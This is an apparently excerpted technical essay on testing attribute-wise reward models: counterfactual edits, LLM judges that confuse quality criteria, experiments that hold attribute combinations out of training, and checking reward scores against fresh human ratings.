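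Suppose a correctness head gives long wrong answers 2 extra points if they are polished, but none if they are sloppy. The tester starts with sloppy wrong answers, and the rewriter polishes every answer it rewrites. The long and short rewrites are then both polished, so the estimated effect of length is 2, although the true effect on the original answers is 0. A fault that occurs only in sloppy answers would also go undetected. The tester could still report 2 as the effect of length in polished text, where the estimate is accurate.

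### Averages that hide a rare combination

The average effect can hide a serious error even when it is estimated perfectly. The hypothetical Head C adds 2 points for length, but only when the answer is wrong. If 90% of the test responses are right, the average effect of length is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 points. Head A, which adds 0.8 points for length whether or not the answer is right, looks four times worse by this measure. If only 2% of the responses were wrong, Head C's average effect would be 0.04 points, which a tester could easily dismiss as noise.

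RATE can also calculate the average effect separately for responses that already have the attribute and for those that don't. In an equal mix of the three combinations in Head C's training data, all the long answers are right, so the average effect among them is 0. Half of the short answers are wrong, so the average effect among them is 1. Reber and colleagues found that these two averages sometimes differ substantially in real reward models. A difference suggests that something interacts with the edited attribute, but it doesn't identify what.

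Estimating the effect of length separately for right and wrong answers would solve the problem. This requires enough wrong answers to edit, but they can be short, and short wrong answers may be common even when there are no long ones.

### A proposal for separate heads

The following extension of RATE to attribute-wise reward models is a proposal and not an established method. A tester edits each attribute in turn, records the change in every head's score, and keeps the results for different starting combinations apart. For the edit of attribute $j$, head $k$ and starting combination $z$, the quantity to estimate is

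$$\Delta_{jk}(z) = \mathbb{E}\big[s_k(x, y'_j) - s_k(x, y''_j) \,\big|\, z\big]$$

where $y'_j$ is the edited response and $y''_j$ is the same response edited back. Human raters grade both texts on every attribute, which provides the change that each head ought to show.

Here is an invented example with three heads. The correctness scores are Head C's, and the changes in the human ratings are in brackets.

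| Edit | Starting combination | Correctness head | Verbosity head | Coherence head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lengthen | Right, short | 0.0 (0.0) | 2.9 (3.0) | −0.1 (0.0) |
| Lengthen | Wrong, short | 2.0 (0.0) | 3.0 (3.0) | 0.1 (0.0) |
| Insert an error | Right, short | −3.0 (−3.0) | 0.1 (0.0) | −0.6 (0.0) |
| Insert an error | Right, long | −1.0 (−3.0) | 0.0 (0.0) | −0.6 (0.0) |

The verbosity head works well. The coherence head takes off 0.6 points for a factual error whether the answer is short or long, so its score depends on correctness in general, with no interaction between correctness and length. The correctness head passes if the tester only edits short, correct answers, because lengthening them doesn't change its score and adding an error lowers it by the right amount. Its fault appears in the second and fourth rows. The difference between the two lengthening rows is the −2 point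 interaction that a crossed test set would measure.

A tester can build the missing combination, a long wrong answer, by editing a short right answer twice. Inserting an error and then lengthening the answer takes Head C's score from 4 to 1 to 3, while lengthening it first and then inserting the error takes the score from 4 to 4 to 3. If the final scores differ, at least one edit had a side effect. For example, the rewriter might have corrected the error while lengthening the answer. Equal final scores are reassuring but don't prove that the edits had no side effects, because the edits could add the same polish in both orders. Using the same false claim in both orders also helps, so that one doesn't end with a minor slip and the other with a fundamental mistake.

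Reber and colleagues paid about $60 for GPT-4o to rewrite each of 25,000 film reviews twice. With five two-valued attributes, there are 5 × 16 = 80 ways to edit one attribute while the other four stay at a given setting. With 100 responses for each, the tester would rewrite 8,000 responses twice each, which would cost about $20 at the same price per response. Having people grade them would cost far more. The table would have 80 × 5 = 400 entries, one for each edit and head. Even if every head were accurate, about 20 entries would differ from the human ratings by chance at the usual 5% significance level, so the tester should check any surprising entry on new responses.

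### Judges that confuse the criteria

An early study, *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* (Hu, Gao and colleagues, 2024), used the basic layout of this table, with language-model judges in place of heads. The researchers edited 1,000 summaries, paraphrases and descriptions of data in 18 ways. Each edit damaged one aspect of quality, for instance by adding spelling mistakes, contradicting the source or removing a sentence. The judges then scored the texts from 1 to 5 on 11 aspects. Forty human annotators checked which aspects each type of edit should affect, and agreed with the researchers' expectations in 94.4% of cases when they had detailed definitions.

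The table below gives the average drop in GPT-3.5's scores for four of the edits.

| Edit | Grammar | Coherence | No contradiction | No unsupported claims | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistakes | 3.65 | 1.16 | 1.22 | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| Conflicting fact | 2.78 | 2.91 | 3.68 | 3.41 | 2.52 |
| Unsupported detail | 0.41 | 0.22 | 1.18 | 2.17 | 0.23 |
| Deleted sentence | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.05 | −0.02 | 0.11 |

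Adding a contradiction lowered the texts' grammar scores by 2.78 points, even though the judge's instructions defined grammar "regardless of its content and meaning". Spelling mistakes affected the scores more selectively. Deleting a sentence led to a different kind of failure, because the informativeness score should have dropped but barely did.

GPT-4 was better at detecting damage to the relevant aspect, but even more likely to lower unrelated scores. Prometheus, a smaller model trained for evaluation, did worst at both. Telling the judge to consider only the stated criterion had little effect. GPT-3.5's excessive sensitivity to grammar and contradictions persisted when the instructions contained no criterion, so Hu and colleagues concluded that it came from the model's default way of judging rather than from badly written definitions.

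These results are strong evidence that editing one aspect of a text can change its scores on other aspects, at least for judges from 2023 and 2024. They provide little evidence about unfamiliar combinations, because the original texts scored about 5 on everything and each edit produced a text with one main flaw. No edit damaged the grammar of a text that was already false, for example, so the results don't show how the aspects interact.

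An attribute-wise reward model might avoid some of this confusion because it receives no written criteria, but its heads share one network. *Beyond Scores* (2026) traced the effect of damaged summaries through two language-model judges and found that the early layers represented the damage the same way for every criterion, while differences between criteria appeared in later parts of the network. If a reward model works similarly, a contradiction will change the features that every head receives, and each head's training must determine whether its score responds to that change.

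### Newer replications

*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a review of language-model judges, treats confusion between criteria as a lack of discriminant validity, a measure's ability to distinguish its target from related qualities. Several later experiments use edits to test for this confusion, with mixed results.

*Aspect-Guided Multi-Level Perturbation Analysis of Large Language Models in Automated Peer Review* (2025) altered the contribution, soundness or presentation of research papers and had a language model review them. Damaging a paper's soundness changed its soundness score by less than 0.01 points on a four-point scale and lowered its contribution score by 0.02. No edit changed any of the three aspect scores by more than 0.03 points, so the model's problem was missing the damage more than confusing the aspects.

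*How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (2026) found that rewriting papers along one rhetorical dimension raised several scores together. Among papers with low original ratings, positive rewrites on the technical dimension raised presentation by 0.27 points, contribution by 0.28 and soundness by 0.18. But negative rewrites also raised these scores, by 0.13, 0.15 and 0.10. Roughly half of the increase thus occurred whichever direction the rewrite took, as expected under RATE's logic if the rewriter improved the prose each time. Selecting papers with low ratings may also have contributed, because some of those ratings were low by chance and would have risen on a second reading. Subtracting the increases under negative rewrites from those under positive rewrites leaves effects of about 0.14, 0.13 and 0.08.

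Chen and colleagues tested seven recent judges on whether a claim went beyond its evidence. They measured how often the judges kept their verdict after an edit that should not matter, and how often they changed it after an edit that should. Human annotators decided which edits mattered. The judges kept their verdict in 94.5% of cases where the edit should not matter, but changed it in only 31.9% of cases where it should. Extending a claim to a new domain changed 44.5% of verdicts, while removing a hedge such as "may" changed 21.0%.

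This experiment covered only one criterion, so it doesn't measure confusion between criteria. It does show why a tester shouldn't look only for unwanted score changes. A head that gave every response the same score would have no off-target effects, and Head B, whose scores hardly vary, would have almost none. To detect such heads, a tester also has to include edits meant to change the attribute the head scores.

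*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) kept the response fixed and reversed the meaning of the criterion, which should have reversed every verdict. The verdict reversed in only 16.8% of pairs for responses from Gemma and 32.2% for responses from LLaMA. Mistral-7B wrote the reversed criteria and people checked them only informally, so flawed rewording may explain some of the failures. Still, the rates are so low that the judges were probably relying largely on a general impression of the response. Newer judges evidently still have the problem that Hu and colleagues described, although none of these experiments tested the heads of a reward model.

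### Edits as training data

Developers can also use edits to train reward models. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) introduces one such method, called Crome. For each question, a language model lists the attributes that should determine an answer's quality, such as accuracy and relevance. It then rewrites answers to improve or worsen one attribute, and the reward model learns to prefer the better version.

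Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that other attributes may change along with the intended one. If the clearer version of an answer about tax law is also shorter, the reward model could learn to prefer short answers. Their remedy is to attach both versions to an unrelated question, perhaps one about baking bread, and label them a tie. Neither is any use there, so the model should not favour the shorter one. For a score difference $\Delta$, the training penalty for a tie is

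$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log \sigma(\Delta) + \log \sigma(-\Delta)\big]$$

It has its minimum of 0.69 at $\Delta = 0$ and rises to 1.13 when the scores differ by 2.

Crome raised average accuracy on RewardBench from 81.2% to 87.8%, using Gemma-2-9B as the base model and a design that compares two answers directly. It also did better than both an ordinary model and an earlier augmentation method on 21 of 23 kinds of altered input, such as paraphrases and answers with irrelevant text added. The ties seem to help, since a version without them did worse, but they only cover irrelevant answers. A model could learn to ignore length when an answer is off topic and still reward it otherwise, which would itself be an interaction between relevance and length.

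*DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses edits to set the weight of each training example. Simple rules remove formatting, repetition or flattering phrases from the preferred answer in a pair. If the edit greatly reduces that answer's lead over the rejected one, the reward model is probably relying on surface features, and the example gets less weight in that training step. For instance, if the lead falls from 1.0 to 0.4, the weight drops from 1 to 0.4. The weight never falls below 0.1, and the method recalculates it as the model changes.

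For a reward model built on Qwen3-4B, accuracy on RM-Bench's hard comparisons rose from 41.3% to 50.0%. Accuracy on normal comparisons rose from 74.4% to 78.2% and hardly changed on easy ones, so the model got somewhat better at recognising right answers, beyond just losing a preference for elaborate ones. Using the edited answers as extra training pairs worked less well, and overall accuracy fell from 73.1% to 71.8% at the higher of two settings. The edits may have been too unreliable to serve as labels. For chat, an edit only has to share 55% of its words with the original, so a long answer with "not" inserted would easily pass.

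Bharadwaj and colleagues did train on edited answers, using GPT-4o to add a flaw such as vagueness or jargon to rejected answers and training reward models to prefer the original chosen answers. The models' disagreement with human majorities on edited pairs fell from 39.4% to 32.5% on average, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for list formatting and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. The models' preference for list formatting had matched people's before the training, so the training overcorrected. All three methods train single-score models. For an attribute-wise model, developers could train the edited attribute's head to score the two answers differently and the other heads to score them equally, but only if human ratings confirmed that the other attributes had stayed the same.

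### Why the test needs different edits

A reward model trained on edits may learn to recognise the editor's style instead of the edited attribute. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' added pairs, the GPT-4o rewrite was always the worse answer. The model could reduce its errors by penalising phrases GPT-4o often uses, and it would then do well on new GPT-4o edits without learning anything about vagueness or jargon. A fair test would use another rewriter, different instructions and new prompts, and ideally some edits written by people. RM-Bench is a more demanding test of DynaCF because GPT-4o wrote most of the benchmark's answer styles, while DynaCF makes its training edits with fixed rules. However, both remove formatting and shorten answers, so the test edits still partly resemble the training edits.

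A fixed list of edits can also miss faults that nobody thought of. In *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2025) looked for good answers that a reward model scored too low. They found more of them when the reward model's own scores guided the search than when they asked a language model to edit listed attributes.

To test compositional generalization, developers have to exclude the held-out combination from the edited training data as well as from the original responses. If they lengthen short wrong answers and train on the results, the correctness head may score long wrong answers better, which is a good reason to train on such edits. But a test on long wrong answers would then measure how well the head learned from examples of that combination, not whether it can handle a combination it has never seen.

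## What happens when combinations are held out of training

Editing a response can show that a correctness head overrates long wrong answers, but not why. The training data may have contained no such answers, or they may be hard to judge even with many training examples. To distinguish these explanations, developers can train the same reward model twice, once without long wrong answers and once with them, and compare the two correctness heads on new long wrong answers.

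The two training sets should be the same size, for example 3,000 rated responses each, and contain each attribute value equally often.

| | Held-out set | Control set |
|---|---|---|
| Right, short | 1,000 | 1,333 |
| Right, long | 1,000 | 667 |
| Wrong, short | 1,000 | 667 |
| Wrong, long | 0 | 333 |

Both sets have 2,000 right answers, 1,000 wrong ones, 2,000 short ones and 1,000 long ones, but the correlation between being right and being long is 0.5 in the held-out set and 0 in the control set. No choice of numbers can avoid this difference, because with two-valued attributes the share of each value and the correlation together determine all four counts. The experiment therefore measures the joint effect of the missing combination and the correlation its absence creates.

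Let $e_k^{-}(z)$ be the average absolute error of head $k$ on combination $z$ after training without it, and $e_k^{+}(z)$ the error after training on the control set. The quantity of interest is

$$G_k(z) = e_k^{-}(z) - e_k^{+}(z)$$

If the correctness head is off by 2 points when trained without the combination and by 0.3 points when trained with it, the gap is 1.7 points. If it is off by 2 points either way, the gap is zero and the developer should look for another cause, such as errors that are hard to spot in long texts.

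### Other reasons for a gap, or for no gap

The simplest mistake is to remove the responses that have the combination without replacing them. The model then trains on fewer responses, which could make it worse at everything. Most published experiments have this weakness.

A subtler problem is that developers can withhold ratings of a combination from a reward model, but they can't remove what its base model learned in pretraining. That base model was trained on a large part of the web, including plenty of long wrong answers. *PCFG-based Natural Language Interface Improves Generalization for Controlled Text Generation* (Zhang, Glass and He, 2022) suggests that this can matter. It reports an experiment on FUDGE-NL, a text generator in which a classifier steers a language model towards whatever a written command asks for. When neither part had trained on a certain news topic, the generator wrote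 about that topic on request only 3.8% of the time. When the language model, but not the classifier, had trained on articles about the topic, the figure rose to 20.3%. A simpler generator in the same experiment gained nothing from the extra articles. The experiment withheld a whole topic rather than a combination, but it shows that unlabelled texts can help a model with something its labelled data lack.

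Using the same base model for both training runs keeps the comparison fair. A small gap would then mean that this base model didn't need ratings of long wrong answers, but the result might not hold for a base model with different pretraining. A base model that has already trained on human preferences is also a poor choice, since those preferences may include judgments of the withheld combination.

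A few labelling errors can distort the results when a combination is held out. Suppose a dataset contains 400 long wrong answers and the raters overlooked the error in 10% of them. The developer removes the 360 marked as wrong, but the other 40 stay in the training data with high correctness grades. Every long wrong answer the model still sees then trains it to give the wrong score, so these 40 bad labels could cause a large gap. To prevent this, someone has to check the facts in the long answers that raters marked as right, or the developer can use tasks such as arithmetic, where a program can check the answers.

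### Text classifiers with one combination removed

Mahajan and colleagues used the held-out design to test Compositional Risk Minimization, their method for inferring missing combinations inside the affine hull. They took standard benchmarks in which every input has a label and a second attribute that correlates with the label. They removed one combination from the training and validation data, left the test data unchanged, and repeated this for each combination.

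Two of the benchmarks consist of text. In MultiNLI, a classifier reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. In the usual version, the second attribute is whether the second sentence contains a negation word such as "never". In CivilComments, the classifier decides whether an online comment is toxic, and the second attribute is the demographic group that the comment mentions. The table gives worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the combination where the classifier does worst.

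| Worst-group accuracy (%) | All combinations in training | One combination removed |
|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI, ordinary training | 68.0 | 7.5 |
| MultiNLI, Compositional Risk Minimization | 74.7 | 58.7 |
| CivilComments, ordinary training | 61.0 | 55.9 |
| CivilComments, Compositional Risk Minimization | 70.0 | 67.9 |

The ordinary MultiNLI classifier still had an average accuracy of 68.4% after the removal, so anyone who looked only at the average would have missed the collapse. Guessing among three labels would be right a third of the time, so an accuracy of 7.5% on one combination means that the classifier was systematically wrong there, probably because it had learned to rely on negation words.

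If the additive assumption is roughly correct, the training data don't explain the lost accuracy, because an additive rule can always infer a single missing combination from three of the others. Compositional Risk Minimization recovered most of the lost accuracy on average, but not in every case. Its worst-group accuracy was 31.0% when the most difficult combination was removed from MultiNLI.

Much of the improvement came from recomputing the classifier's offsets for the missing combination. Without that step, the method's worst-group accuracy was 30.4% on MultiNLI and 52.4% on CivilComments, where ordinary training did better. Reward heads have no such offsets, so developers could not apply this step to them directly.

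All these figures measure accuracy on one label, so the experiment does not test several attribute scores for the same text. The training sets with a combination removed were also smaller. A correctness head still has a task similar to the MultiNLI classifier's, since it should judge one property of a text and ignore another that usually accompanies it. The collapse on MultiNLI is a reason to worry about such heads, but the small loss on CivilComments shows that a collapse isn't inevitable.

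### How the choice of split changes the answer

Two attributes with two values each leave little choice about what to hold out, but more attributes allow an enormous number of splits, and the result depends on which one the researchers pick. The clearest evidence comes from CompMCTG, a benchmark for text generators introduced in *Benchmarking and Improving Compositional Generalization of Multi-aspect Controllable Text Generation* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2024). A generator receives a list of attributes, such as negative, past tense and Mexican food, and writes a text that should have all of them. A reward head does the reverse and predicts the attribute from the text, so the benchmark's accuracies don't carry over to reward heads, although its ways of splitting the data do.

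Let $\mathcal{C}$ be the set of all combinations. An eligible split divides it into a training part $\mathcal{C}_{\text{i.d.}}$ and a held-out part $\mathcal{C}_{\text{comp}}$ such that

$$\mathcal{C} = \mathcal{C}_{\text{i.d.}} \cup \mathcal{C}_{\text{comp}}, \qquad \mathcal{C}_{\text{i.d.}} \cap \mathcal{C}_{\text{comp}} = \emptyset$$

and every attribute value in $\mathcal{C}_{\text{comp}}$ also occurs somewhere in $\mathcal{C}_{\text{i.d.}}$. The benchmark has three protocols for choosing such a split. The table shows what each one leaves for training in Fyelp, a set of restaurant reviews labelled for sentiment, tense, type of food and the writer's gender, with 40 combinations and 70,000 texts.

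| Protocol | What it holds out | Combinations left for training | Texts left for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold-Out | One combination, with a new training run for each | 39 | 68,250 |
| Attribute Compound Divergence (ACD) | Half of the combinations, chosen to make the two halves as different as possible | 20 | 35,000 |
| Few-Shot | As many as possible while every value still occurs in training | 5 | 8,750 |

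ACD compares the two halves by the pairs of attribute values they contain. Let $p_j$ be the frequency of pair $j$ among the training combinations and $q_j$ its frequency among the held-out ones. The divergence is

$$D = 1 - \sum_j p_j^{\alpha}\, q_j^{1-\alpha}$$

where $\alpha$ is a setting between 0 and 1. It is 0 if both halves contain the same pairs equally often and 1 if they have no pair in common.

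YELP, another set of reviews in the benchmark, has three attributes with two values each: tense, sentiment, and number (singular or plural). Suppose the training half consists of past-positive-singular and the three combinations that differ from it in one attribute. Each half then has four combinations with three pairs of attribute values each, or 12 pairs. Six kinds of pair occur once in both halves and contribute 1/12 each to the sum. The others occur in only one half and contribute nothing. The divergence is therefore $1 - 6/12 = 0.5$, the highest value that an eligible half-and-half split of these eight combinations can reach.

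Zhong and colleagues tested ten systems. One, DCG, learns to turn a list of attributes into a short sequence of numbers that it places before the text to steer a language model. Its accuracy is the share of requested attributes that classifiers detected in its texts, averaged over four datasets.

| Protocol | Familiar combinations (%) | Held-out combinations (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
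| Hold-Out | 79.7 | 76.7 | 3.1 |
| ACD | 78.4 | 67.7 | 10.7 |
| Few-Shot | 78.9 | 59.3 | 19.6 |

DCG would appear to handle new combinations fairly well if tested only with Hold-Out, but poorly if tested only with Few-Shot.

Part of the explanation is that the missing combination always lies in the affine hull of the training combinations under Hold-Out, but never does under Few-Shot. Few-Shot has only as many training combinations as the largest attribute has values, so each of those values occurs exactly once. In Fyelp, for example, Mexican food might occur only in positive reviews by women in the past tense. To build any combination with Mexican food, an additive rule has to give that training combination a weight of 1 and all the others a weight of 0, which only reproduces the training combination. Even for a perfectly additive generator, these data don't determine what a negative review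 of Mexican food should look like, so Few-Shot tests what a model produces without that information.

ACD includes held-out combinations both inside and outside the hull. Amazon and Mixture have only two attributes each, so ACD reduces to Few-Shot and every held-out combination lies outside the hull. On YELP, all four held-out combinations lie inside the hull in every split that reaches the maximum divergence. Zhong and colleagues report that DCG's accuracy under ACD falls from 66.0% to 64.7% on Fyelp and from 80.1% to 75.7% on YELP. Since the average over all four datasets falls from 78.4% to 67.7%, average accuracy on Amazon and Mixture must fall from roughly 84% to 65%. Most of the ACD drop therefore comes from Amazon and Mixture, where the labels didn't determine the answer.

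The protocols also differ in the amount of training data, and the benchmark has no control that keeps this amount equal. However, accuracy on familiar combinations hardly changes, even when Few-Shot removes seven eighths of the Fyelp texts, so a general shortage of data is unlikely to explain the large drop on held-out combinations. But each attribute value occurs in fewer texts, and DCG might need more examples to learn what the value means.

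Holding out a random half of the combinations is a much milder test. On Fyelp, random halves produced almost no drop for DCG or for CTRL, a language model trained with attribute labels in front of each text, while ACD produced relative drops of 2.0% and 5.7%. The random test is milder because half of 40 combinations, chosen at random, usually leaves most pairs of values in the training data.

A small drop can hide poor performance. PPLM, an older method that adjusts a language model as it generates text, fell only from 41.1% to 40.6% under Hold-Out, because it barely followed the instructions in the first place. Head B, the invented correctness head that scored everything near 2.5, would also show almost no gap if it did so after both training runs. Testers therefore need to report the errors as well as the gap.

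Zhong and colleagues also tried to reduce the drop by simulating it during training. Their method, Meta-MCTG, takes a training step on some combinations, tests the updated model on recombinations of the same attribute values, and uses both results to adjust the original model. Accuracy on held-out combinations rose in 17 of 18 cases, but by 3.64 points at most. Developers could use the same procedure for reward heads if the training data contain enough combinations to simulate the drop, which they don't under Few-Shot.

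### Held-out commands and held-out dialogue

Zhang and colleagues used a different kind of held-out test for FUDGE-NL and for PrefixLM-NL, a language model that reads the command and continues with the text. The commands asked for a topic and a length in news articles, or a sentiment and a length in Yelp reviews. For one topic at a time, such as sport, the researchers left the length out of every training command about that topic. The sports articles stayed in the training data, so the models were trained on long sports articles but never on a command that asked for one. At test time, the commands asked for sports articles of a given length.

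| Both attributes correct (%) | All combinations in training commands | Combination held out |
|---|---|---|
| News, PrefixLM-NL | 61.2 | 59.3 |
| News, FUDGE-NL | 91.4 | 54.8 |
| Yelp, PrefixLM-NL | 54.7 | 53.7 |
| Yelp, FUDGE-NL | 64.0 | 4.6 |

The Yelp data has five sentiments and five lengths, so a generator that ignored the command would be right about 4% of the time. FUDGE-NL did only slightly better, although it was the stronger system when training included all combinations.

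This result matters for reward models because FUDGE-NL relies on a classifier that estimates how well an unfinished text matches the command. The generator is more likely to choose words that raise this estimate. However, the test measured the finished texts, not the classifier's accuracy. The researchers also reduced the classifier's influence for this test, from a setting of 14 to 6 for news and 4 for Yelp, because stronger steering made the texts repetitive, so some of the drop may come from weaker steering. The classifier also gives one score for the whole command, which makes it more like a single-score reward model than a set of heads. The original FUDGE, which has a separate classifier for each attribute, would have been a closer comparison to a set of heads, but the held-out test didn't include it.

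The design resembles the gap between safety and verbosity ratings in ArmoRM's training data. As with the sports articles, some of the texts may well be both unsafe and wordy, even though they have only one of the two labels.

*Seen to Unseen* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) presents DailyDialog-CG, a dataset built from everyday conversations. This dataset removes the texts as well. Each reply has one of six emotions and one of four acts, such as informing or asking a question. Of the 24 combinations, 18 are used for training (12,504 examples) and 6 for testing (1,970 examples). CTRL's replies had the right emotion 71.3% of the time for familiar combinations and 67.3% for unseen ones. Its accuracy on the act fell from 43.2% to 33.5%. The accuracy of DCG, which the same researchers designed for this task, fell by only 0.4 points on emotion and 0.1 on the act.

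The familiar and unseen figures come from different combinations, and no model in the comparison trained on the six unseen ones. Those six may be harder to write, as a surprised question may be harder than a happy one. But DCG wrote replies for the same combinations and lost almost nothing, which suggests that difficulty doesn't fully explain CTRL's larger drop. Measuring how much of that drop came from leaving the six combinations out of training would require a control model trained on all 24.

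### What the scoring classifiers had trained on

In all three studies, classifiers graded the generated texts. If a grader has the same gap in its training data as the generator, its mistakes can look like the generator's. Suppose a generator gets a two-valued attribute right 80% of the time for every combination. A grader that is 98% accurate on familiar combinations and 88% accurate on unseen ones would put the generator's accuracy at 78.8% and 72.8%, a 6-point drop caused entirely by the grader's errors.

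| Study | Combinations in the graders' training data | Comparison with people on held-out combinations |
|---|---|---|
| CompMCTG | All, equally often | Yes, on small samples |
| FUDGE-NL and PrefixLM-NL | The classification dataset, with no reported removals | None reported |
| DailyDialog-CG | Not stated | No separate result |

CompMCTG handled this best because its graders had trained on every combination, although not all of them were accurate. On Fyelp, the classifier for the writer's gender was right only 70.7% of the time, and the four classifiers averaged 84%, so even a perfect generator would have scored about 84%. Three people also rated, from 1 to 5, how well samples of ten texts matched the requested combination. Their average rating for DCG fell from 3.90 to 3.84 under Hold-Out and from 3.88 to 3.39 under ACD. The samples are small, but the ratings follow the same pattern as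 the classifiers' scores.

For FUDGE-NL and PrefixLM-NL, a program checked length by counting tokens, which requires no training. Only the topic and sentiment graders could have been at fault, and they were trained on the ordinary datasets. A faulty grader also probably didn't cause FUDGE-NL's collapse, because the same graders evaluated PrefixLM-NL's texts, and PrefixLM-NL's scores barely fell.

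The reliability of the DailyDialog-CG graders is the least certain. Zeng and colleagues say the graders were trained independently but don't specify which combinations were in their training data. The graders' scores correlated with human ratings at 0.52 for emotion and 0.39 for the act. Zeng and colleagues didn't report these figures separately for familiar and unseen combinations, so the paper doesn't show whether the graders were worse on the unseen ones. Part of CTRL's 10-point drop on the act could be grading error.

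A held-out test of a reward model would have the same problem more directly, because the scorer is itself being tested. Another reward model trained on similar data would be unreliable for detecting the first model's errors, so the standard for comparison has to come from people who check the facts.

### Combinations that are hard for most image models

The studies so far don't show whether a failure is due to the particular model or to the combination of attributes. Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues (2025) addressed this question in *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, with more than 5,000 training runs on images of simple objects, cars and scenes. Their task is closer to attribute-wise scoring than text generation is, because each model predicts several attributes from an image, such as shape, size and colour. An answer was correct only if every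 attribute was right.

The researchers varied how many attribute values a held-out combination shared with the most similar training combination, while keeping the number of training images and combinations fixed. If training includes small blue cubes and large red cubes, for instance, a small red cube shares two of its three values with each. On two of the six datasets, most models were nearly perfect when the test combinations shared more than one value with a training example, but struggled when some shared only one. Almost all models were accurate on familiar combinations, so the images themselves were not too difficult.

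Most of the architectures had trouble with certain pairs of attributes, including shape and size. This may be because both affect an object's outline, so a network can easily confuse them, whereas colour is easier to separate. Correctness and completeness may be a similar pair in text, since raters infer both from what an answer claims. A tester who held out only one easy pair could overestimate a reward model.

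Accuracy on held-out combinations also depended on the network's design. When all attributes shared a standard network called ResNet-18, it got 11.3% right on a dataset of abstract puzzles and 24.7% on a dataset of rendered scenes. Using a separate network for each attribute raised these figures to 76.1% and 54.0%. Giving each attribute only its own first layer, with the rest shared, reached 66.2% and 54.3% with at most 16% more parameters. Most attribute-wise reward models share the whole network up to the heads, like the weakest of these designs. It is unknown whether separate networks would help with text, because correctness and style depend on the same words in a way that shape and colour don't depend on the same pixels.

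### The search for a direct test

As of December 2026, a limited search, mainly of papers from the previous year and a half, had found no study that holds combinations of attributes out of a reward model's training and then tests each head on them. Such a study may exist, but it isn't well known.

The closest papers use rewards to train other models and test those models, rather than the rewards, on new combinations. *Correlation-Weighted Multi-Reward Optimization for Compositional Generation* (2026) uses separate rewards for properties such as size, number and spatial position to train an image generator on prompts that combine several concepts. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) rewards a language model separately for getting the parts of an answer right and for putting them together correctly. Training with both rewards gave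 more exact matches on new combinations than training with either one alone.

The published evidence covers models related to reward heads. Text classifiers can fail badly on a combination missing from training, text generators fail by amounts that depend on the train-test split, and image models that predict several attributes often fail too. These results make a similar failure in reward heads plausible, but they don't show how large it would be.

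### The missing experiment

The experiment would need no new methods. A developer starts with a language model that has not been trained on human preferences, adds heads for correctness, verbosity and perhaps coherence, and trains them on a held-out set and a control set like those at the start of this section. Every response needs a grade for every attribute. If the language model stays frozen, it processes each response only once, and retraining the linear heads is a small regression problem. This makes it practical to hold out each of the four combinations of correctness and length in turn, and to repeat the experiment with other pairs of attributes.

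Finding enough long wrong answers may be harder. If they made up 2% of a dataset the size of HelpSteer2, there would be about 430. That would cover the 333 in the control set but leave fewer than 100 for testing. It would be better to have several writers produce a crossed test set for new prompts on familiar subjects and raters who check the facts grade it.

Before training, the developer should use the rank check to confirm that the held-out combination lies in the affine hull. Any tuning, including the choice of learning rate and training time, must use only familiar combinations. Otherwise, information about the held-out combination leaks into the model.

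A moderate number of test answers would be enough to detect a serious fault. Suppose the difference between the two models' errors on the same answer has a standard deviation of 1 point. With 100 long wrong answers, the average gap has a standard error of 0.1. Results also vary between training runs. If the average error after full fine-tuning has a standard deviation of 0.2 points across random seeds, five runs of each model add a standard error of $0.2\sqrt{2/5} \approx 0.13$. The combined standard error is about 0.16, so a gap of half a point would be easy to detect. Collecting more answers would then help little, because most of the uncertainty comes from the training runs.

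Two additions would make the results more useful. The test could compare a shared network with a separate network for each attribute, as in the image study. It could also add the missing combination back in steps, with 10, 30, 100 and then 333 long wrong answers in training, while keeping the size of the set and the share of each attribute value constant. If 30 answers close most of the gap, developers can fix the problem by collecting a few ratings for each rare combination. If the gap is still large with 333, the cause is probably the network or the ratings.

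The developer should publish the average signed error of every head on every combination, along with the gap. If the correctness head overrates long wrong answers by 2 points after held-out training but scores them accurately after control training, it has failed at compositional generalization. The combined reward could still be wrong if the correctness head stays accurate but the verbosity head starts to underrate long wrong answers, and testing only the correctness head would miss this.

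## Checking scores against fresh human judgments

The held-out experiment needs correct grades for long wrong answers, and people have to provide them unless a program can check the answers. A language model told to "write a wrong but clear answer" may write one that is right or unclear. If the tester trusts the intended label, a correctness head that scores such an answer accurately will appear to have made a mistake. Counterfactual edits carry the same risk.

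*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* describes an experiment with this problem. Mistral-7B, a small language model, wrote two responses to each of about 500 medical conversations, one meant to satisfy a criterion and one meant to violate it. Another model judged both responses, and its verdict changed as expected in only 37.7% of 493 pairs. The researchers acknowledge that badly written responses may explain some of the failures. For example, if 30% of the pairs contained no real contrast and the judge never changed its verdict on those, it would have judged 37.7/70 = 54% of the rest correctly. The researchers checked the responses only qualitatively. Separating Mistral-7B's mistakes from the judge's would require a human rating of each response.

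Those ratings must be fresh, meaning that people make them for the test, on responses not used to train the scorer. A head may have learned the mistakes in its training ratings, and comparing its scores with those same ratings would count the mistakes as successes.

### Collecting the ratings

The tester first samples equal numbers of answers from each combination of attributes, such as right and short, right and long, wrong and short, and wrong and long. A random sample could contain too few of the rare combinations. If 2% of ordinary answers are long and wrong, a random sample of 300 contains about six of them. The answers can come from a crossed test set, a rated dataset or edited answers. The tester must not use the head's scores to select them, because choosing long answers with suspiciously high correctness scores would exaggerate the head's errors.

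A program can measure length, but people have to confirm which answers are wrong, and their mistakes matter a lot when a combination is rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 long answers are wrong and raters misjudge 5% of both the right and the wrong answers. They mark 19 of the wrong answers and 49 of the 980 right ones as wrong. The "long and wrong" group then has 68 answers, 72% of which are actually right. The tester therefore needs one set of ratings to sort the responses and an independent set to compare with the scores.

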